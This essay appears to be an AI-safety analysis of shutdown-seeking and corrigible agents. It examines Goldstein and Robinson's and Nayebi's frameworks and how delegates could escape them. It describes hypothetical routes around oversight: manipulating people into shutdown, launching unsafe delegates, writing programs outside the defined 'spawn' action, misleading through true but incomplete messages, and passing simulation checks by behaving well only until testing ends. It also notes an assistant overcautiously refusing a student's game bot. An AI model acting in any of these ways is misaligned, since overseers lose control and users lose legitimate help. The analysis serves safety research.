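Goldstein and Robinson propose an agent whose only final goal is for people to shut it down. They argue that designers could instil this goal through reinforcement learning, and that the agent would lack some of the usual incentives to gain power. It could also provide "trip wires" for dangerous capabilities, presumably because an agent that became able to break out of its restrictions would use that ability to switch itself off.

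They compare their approach with that of Soares and colleagues, but they don't make the following argument about delegates, which is derived from their work. To get useful work from such an agent, people could promise to shut it down when it finishes a job. The agent would then want whichever delegate finishes soonest. If an unrestricted delegate takes three hours and a shutdownable one takes four, the agent would choose the unrestricted one. It wouldn't care what the delegate does afterwards, because by then it would have been shut down, as it wanted.

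Inheritance could even be a drawback. A copy of the agent wants its own shutdown, not its parent's, so it will help the parent only if doing so also gets the copy shut down. The parent would do better with a delegate that cares about finishing the job and has no interest in shutdown.

A more serious problem arises if the agent can get itself shut down by alarming people. Soares and colleagues worried that an agent rewarded for shutting down would manipulate people into pressing the button. Launching a dangerous delegate might be a quick way to do that, in which case the agent would want its delegate to be unsafe. Goldstein and Robinson argue that designers can solve the manipulation problem, and any solution would also have to cover manipulation through delegates.

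Designers could change the goal so that it counts as achieved only when the agent and everything it has set running have stopped, much as Carey and Everitt define shutdown. The parent would then have a strong reason, even when nobody is watching, to build only delegates that stop, because an unstoppable one would prevent it from ever reaching its goal. But designers would again have to define what the agent has set running, and an agent with too wide a definition might try to stop unrelated machines.

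### How Nayebi's ranked values work

Nayebi published his framework in 2025 and a revised workshop version in 2026. The agent in both versions scores its choices on five terms:

1. *Deference*: it gains a point for waiting for human approval, and loses one for acting without approval or switching itself off.
2. *Switch access*: it loses points for changing the predicted chance that the off switch will work.
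3. *Truthfulness*: it gains a point if everything it says is true, and loses one otherwise.
4. *Caution*: it loses points for changing how well various other aims could be achieved, which is a way of measuring side effects.
5. *Usefulness*: it gains or loses up to a fixed limit, $B$, according to how well the task goes.

The agent multiplies each term by a weight and adds up the results. The weights $\alpha_1$ to $\alpha_5$ decrease down the list, with gaps between them. One of the conditions is

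$$\alpha_1 > \alpha_3 + \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha_4 + B\alpha_5$$

For example, let the limit on usefulness be 10 and the weights be 0.7, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.01. The right-hand side is then 0.4 + 0.15 + 0.1 = 0.65, which is below 0.7. Acting without approval moves the agent from +1 to −1 on deference, a weighted loss of 1.4. The best possible change in usefulness, from −10 to +10, adds only 0.2. Even a lie and a drastic side effect that brought gains elsewhere could not make up the difference.

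So far this covers one agent in one round. In the version with many rounds, the agent can take an action called *spawn*, which starts a new agent from source code, a set of parameters or a prompt. Nayebi requires "corrigible progeny", meaning that every spawned agent must shut down on request, not interfere with its switch, and spawn only agents that meet the same conditions.

The five terms don't give the parent a reason to meet this requirement. None of them directly scores what its delegates are like, and the switch in the second term is the parent's own. Nayebi defines *spawn* so that the new agent receives the parent's values, so his theorem about many rounds assumes inheritance rather than deriving it from the parent's preferences. If engineers can make the real action work this way, the parent can't use it to create an unrestricted delegate. But Nayebi's examples of other actions include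 writing, and a parent that can write files might create a delegate outside the definition of *spawn* by putting a planning program where another system will run it.

The theorem also limits the probability of failure when the agent has learned its values only approximately. The agent fails if it acts without approval, switches itself off, tells a lie or takes an irreversible step. Launching an unsafe delegate counts as a failure only if the launch involves one of these, for instance because the caution term registers it as irreversible. If the parent truthfully describes a delegate, gets approval and launches it, and the delegate later ignores its off switch, the parent may not have failed in this sense.

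The limit also becomes much weaker over time. If the agent discounts each later round by 10%, the limit for 100 rounds is about 339,000 times the limit for one. Unless the errors are tiny, the limit soon exceeds 100% and rules nothing out. Each delegate that learned the values approximately would also add errors of its own.

In the 2026 version, Nayebi keeps the condition on progeny and the list of failures. He now writes that one "could", rather than "we would", hard-wire the values and make every new agent inherit them. He also warns that the framework is not ready to apply to current language models. He adds a penalty to the caution score for changes the agent makes to its own values, which protects the parent's values but not its delegates'.

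Designers could apply the same idea to delegates by adding a term for whether every agent the parent starts has the right values. Caution ranks above usefulness, so with suitable weights no gain on the task could make up for a loss on this term. The parent would then have a preference about its delegates, whereas Nayebi only stipulates what they are like. That preference could apply to delegates the parent creates without using *spawn*.

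### Approving each act of building

The deference term already gives people some control over delegates. *Spawn* is an ordinary action in Nayebi's model, so the parent has to propose it and wait each time, and the human can refuse however sure the parent is that the delegate will be safe. The deferential parent that was 99% sure left out the delegate's switch, but a parent with ranked values would still ask before launching the delegate.

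The veto also covers attempts to bypass *spawn*, so a parent must ask before writing a planning program to a shared server. It can't lie about the program, but Nayebi notes that a true message can leave out something important. He relies on the caution term to discourage such omissions.

The veto's protection depends on how well the human judges delegates, and she has to judge each one before it has done anything, perhaps from a short description and a name. Suppose one launch in ten is unsafe and she catches 80% of the unsafe ones. If a parent proposes 50 launches, she will approve one unsafe delegate on average.

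She may also have to approve far more than launches. Delegates that inherit deference wait for permission too, so a parent with twenty delegates that each take fifty actions would send her a thousand requests on top of its own. People who get that many requests will probably start approving them without reading them. Designers could require approval only for launches and a few other dangerous actions, but they would then need a rule for recognizing a launch.

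Approval before a launch doesn't guarantee control afterwards either. In Nayebi's 2026 version, shutdown means the agent itself is off while the rest of the world continues. His condition on progeny requires each delegate to shut down when someone asks it to, but doesn't require them all to shut down when someone gives the order to the parent. To stop them all, people would have to know which delegates exist and reach every one.

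### Can anyone check an arbitrary delegate?

If the parent's values don't guarantee a safe delegate, an overseer could test each delegate before it runs, but Nayebi proves that no general test always gives the right answer. His proof uses the *halting problem*, the question of whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. No procedure can answer that question correctly for every program.

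No test can determine, for every agent and environment, whether the agent could ever violate corrigibility. If one existed, we could use it to find out whether any given computer program stops. We would build an agent that runs the program and violates corrigibility if and only if the program stops, then test that agent. But no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it stops.

This rules out only a test that works for all agents and over unlimited time. An overseer can still prove things about a particular agent, such as a short script whose every possible step is known. It can also confirm that a copy is exact, so anything people have established about the parent's program applies to the copy's. The result is therefore a good argument for limiting the kinds of delegate an agent may build. Nayebi also uses it to show that if someone hacked the agent and overwrote its values,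 nobody could be certain in general what the altered agent would do.

Nayebi offers a more limited check in its place. The overseer chooses a number of steps, repeatedly simulates the agent for that many steps, and records how often it violates the conditions. He argues that this requires a manageable amount of computation and can show whether the agent passes without exposing its parameters or its users' data.

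A delegate that behaves well until after the last simulated step will pass, and one built to win people's trust first might behave this way. The check in Nayebi's proof is also lenient, because it reports an agent as safe if the estimated rate of violations is below one in four. Given enough simulations, it would usually pass an agent that misbehaved in one run out of ten, although his definition of safety requires that the agent never misbehave during the simulated steps. A stricter overseer could reject any agent with a single violation, but even a thousand clean runs would show with 95% confidence only that the rate was below about 0.3%. That may be enough for a delegate that formats spreadsheets, but a parent that launches a thousand of them could still expect up to three failures.

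### The price of caring about delegates

An agent that prefers stoppable delegates gives people more protection than one that is indifferent, but it may also interfere with agents it did not build. Suppose it counts every unstoppable agent in the world as a loss of 3 units. If another company runs an unstoppable agent and disabling it takes 1 unit of effort, the agent with the preference gains 2 units by disabling it. It has a similar reason to stop people from building one. An indifferent agent has neither motive, because it gives no weight to whether other agents can be stopped.

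Designers could limit the preference to agents that the parent builds itself. The parent would then leave other companies' agents alone, but it could persuade a person or another agent to build an unstoppable delegate for it. A preference about every agent the parent helps to bring about would prevent this, but it would cover too much. A coding assistant asked to help a student write a bot for a computer game would be helping to create an agent with no off switch, so it might refuse or add a switch that the student didn't ask for.

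Nayebi's caution term could be adapted to discourage interference with other agents. It compares what happens after the agent's action with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. Suppose the term included the number of running agents that people can't stop. Launching one would count against the parent, but so would disabling one that was already running, because both change the number, so the parent would have no reason to police other agents. But the parent would also be reluctant to add an off switch to someone else's agent, even when the owner asked it to, because caution takes priority over usefulness.

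All of these preferences depend on a definition of "delegate" or "agent", and *Corrigibility Transformation* says the boundaries of agents need more research. A narrow definition may lead the parent to build something just outside it, while a wide one could make it hesitate over every scheduling script. Indifferent designs avoid the problem only because they don't try to control delegates. Requiring approval for every action also works without a definition, but the human then has to recognize when running an ordinary-looking script would launch an agent.
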